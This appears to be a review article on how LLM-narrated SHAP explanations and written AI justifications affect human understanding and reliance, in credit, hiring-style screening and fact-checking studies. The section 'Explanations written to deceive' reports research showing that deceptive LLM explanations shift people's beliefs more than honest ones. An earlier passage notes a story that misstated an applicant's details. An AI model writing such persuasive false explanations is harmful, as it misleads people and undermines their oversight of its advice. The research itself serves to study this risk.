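Two recruiters are too few to represent a profession, and the chart was poor. Its bars showed sums of weights from the diagram rather than SHAP values, and they stood for individual vacancies and candidates that the participants had never heard of. The job candidates said that bars for their own skills would have been useful. The company representatives preferred a simplified diagram to the text, which they had to reread to understand.

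*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) provides the better evidence on SHAP. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into "SHAPstories" of at most eight sentences. In one survey, 66 crowd workers found the stories a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction in 93.2% of cases. The workers didn't see the SHAP values, so they could judge only whether a story was plausible.

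The 36 data scientists in a second survey also saw the chart and were less impressed. They found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases. Only 38.9% said a story made them more confident in their own understanding, but 83.3% would probably use the stories to explain predictions to a general audience. Five complained that the stories rested on assumptions that were not necessarily correct, and one called a story "postulating beyond the facts".

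Readers have reason to be wary of written explanations because they can misstate the facts. In one example from the paper, GPT-4 wrote that a rejected loan applicant lived in their own house, although the table of the applicant's details listed the housing as rented.

In a third survey, Martens and colleagues tested comprehension by having 68 people answer four questions about credit decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart.

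| Task | With a story | With a SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the model's reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how a change in two features would affect the model's decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The first comparison is slightly biased toward the stories, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to end every story with a summary, and choosing a summary is much easier for someone who has just read one. The second task is a better test of understanding, and the stories helped with that too. Most participants also found the stories easier than the charts and would rather use them.

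### What prose does to decisions

In the fourth task, participants played a bank employee and decided whether to accept the applicant. The stories had helped them understand the model, but they agreed with its decision no more often with the stories than with the chart. Each person made only one such decision in each format, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Martens and his co-authors recorded only whether people agreed with the model, not whether the applicant was a good risk.

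*Quality Without Usefulness* tested narrated SHAP values on more tasks, but its "readers" were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Its comparison between real and placebo texts also used these models, so that result is not evidence about people. In its most worrying experiment, the researchers fed an electricity-forecasting model false figures for past consumption, too low for winter and too high for summer. The language models had to label each forecast as reliable or unreliable. They labelled 30% of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable when given the SHAP values alone, but only 15% when also given a narrative.

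The narratives described the SHAP values for the false figures as if they made sense, which apparently made the forecasts look sound. Human readers might react differently, especially if they know how much electricity a household uses in winter. But a company could test its own staff in the same way by slipping a few corrupted cases into a trial.

Writing attributions out as prose has made models easier to understand, but these studies don't show that it leads people to make better decisions or agree with the model more. The evidence that prose increases agreement comes from language models that explained their own advice.

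#### Pass or reject

The most relevant experiment for recruiters is one on screening proposals. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations that had been entered in a health competition run by MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and others saw the recommendation with written reasons.

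Later coverage describes all 228 evaluators as experienced, but the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that 72 were experts and 156 were non-expert community screeners.

The consultancy Okoone reports that evaluators agreed with the language model about 75% of the time whether or not they saw its reasons. Those who worked alone reached the same verdict as the model 54% of the time. Four human experts set the standard for a correct decision. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, by this standard, plain recommendations improved people's decisions but recommendations with reasons did not.

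The reasons did the most harm when the model recommended rejection. Evaluators who read them were especially likely to follow that recommendation. They rejected more proposals that the experts would have advanced, but also advanced fewer that the experts would have rejected. An organisation that fears bad projects more than missed opportunities might accept that tradeoff, but a recruiter who is short of good candidates probably would not.

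An overall agreement rate can hide such a shift. Suppose a model recommends rejecting 50 proposals and passing 50. An evaluator who follows 40 of the rejections and 35 of the passes agrees with the model 75 times and rejects 55 proposals. An evaluator who follows 45 of the rejections and 30 of the passes also agrees 75 times, but rejects 65.

The amount of harm the reasons did is less certain than the coverage suggests. In the 2025 version of the paper, both groups with AI advice did better than the people who worked alone, and the reasons added no further improvement. In the later version, the reasons cancelled the benefit of the advice. The experts' verdicts are also opinions about early ideas and don't show which ones succeeded.

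Wright quotes the researchers' view that the narratives worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Evaluators may have taken fluent writing as a sign of competence, as people can with a professional-looking chart. The writing also gives an evaluator a ready-made justification for saying no.

#### More persuasive wording

If persuasive writing is the problem, more persuasive writing should make it worse. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

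None of the explanation styles measurably changed people's accuracy. People followed the predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive style did not increase this further, perhaps because readers noticed the exaggeration. In an exploratory follow-up analysis, much of the added reliance came from cases in which GPT-4o was wrong. This would explain why people followed a fairly accurate model more often without becoming more accurate.

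#### Explanations beside the evidence

Written explanations did not increase reliance in *Show me the evidence*, where participants could check the AI's answer against its sources. Each of the 208 participants saw a language model's verdict on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy needed to build it. They could open two documents the verdict was based on, and either use the verdict or ask for more research.

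One group read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty. The second explanation is closer to a narrated attribution because a separate method first identified the passages that affected the model's certainty. A control group read only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty score.

| | Control group | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
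|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Participants who opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Rated helpfulness of the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but people who read them rated them as more helpful and were much less likely to open all the documents. Reading less of the evidence did no measurable harm in this experiment, but the documents were short and one click away, and most people in every group still opened all of them. A recruiter with 200 CVs to review may be more tempted to read the summary without opening the file.

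Whether people can check the advice could explain the contrast with the screening experiment. People can use a document to find out that a claim about windmills is false, but they can't tell from a proposal whether a health venture will succeed. Hiring is more like judging the venture, so recruiters have more reason to worry about the screening result.

#### Explanations written to deceive

Language models can also write fluent arguments for false claims. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did (*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*, 2025). Marusich and colleagues cite the study as evidence that deceptive explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones or no explanation.

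A convincing text is therefore not evidence that the advice is right. If the text narrates an attribution, an employer can at least check it against the SHAP values before a recruiter reads it. When a language model generates a justification for its own recommendation, the employer has to check how often the model's recommendations turn out to be right.
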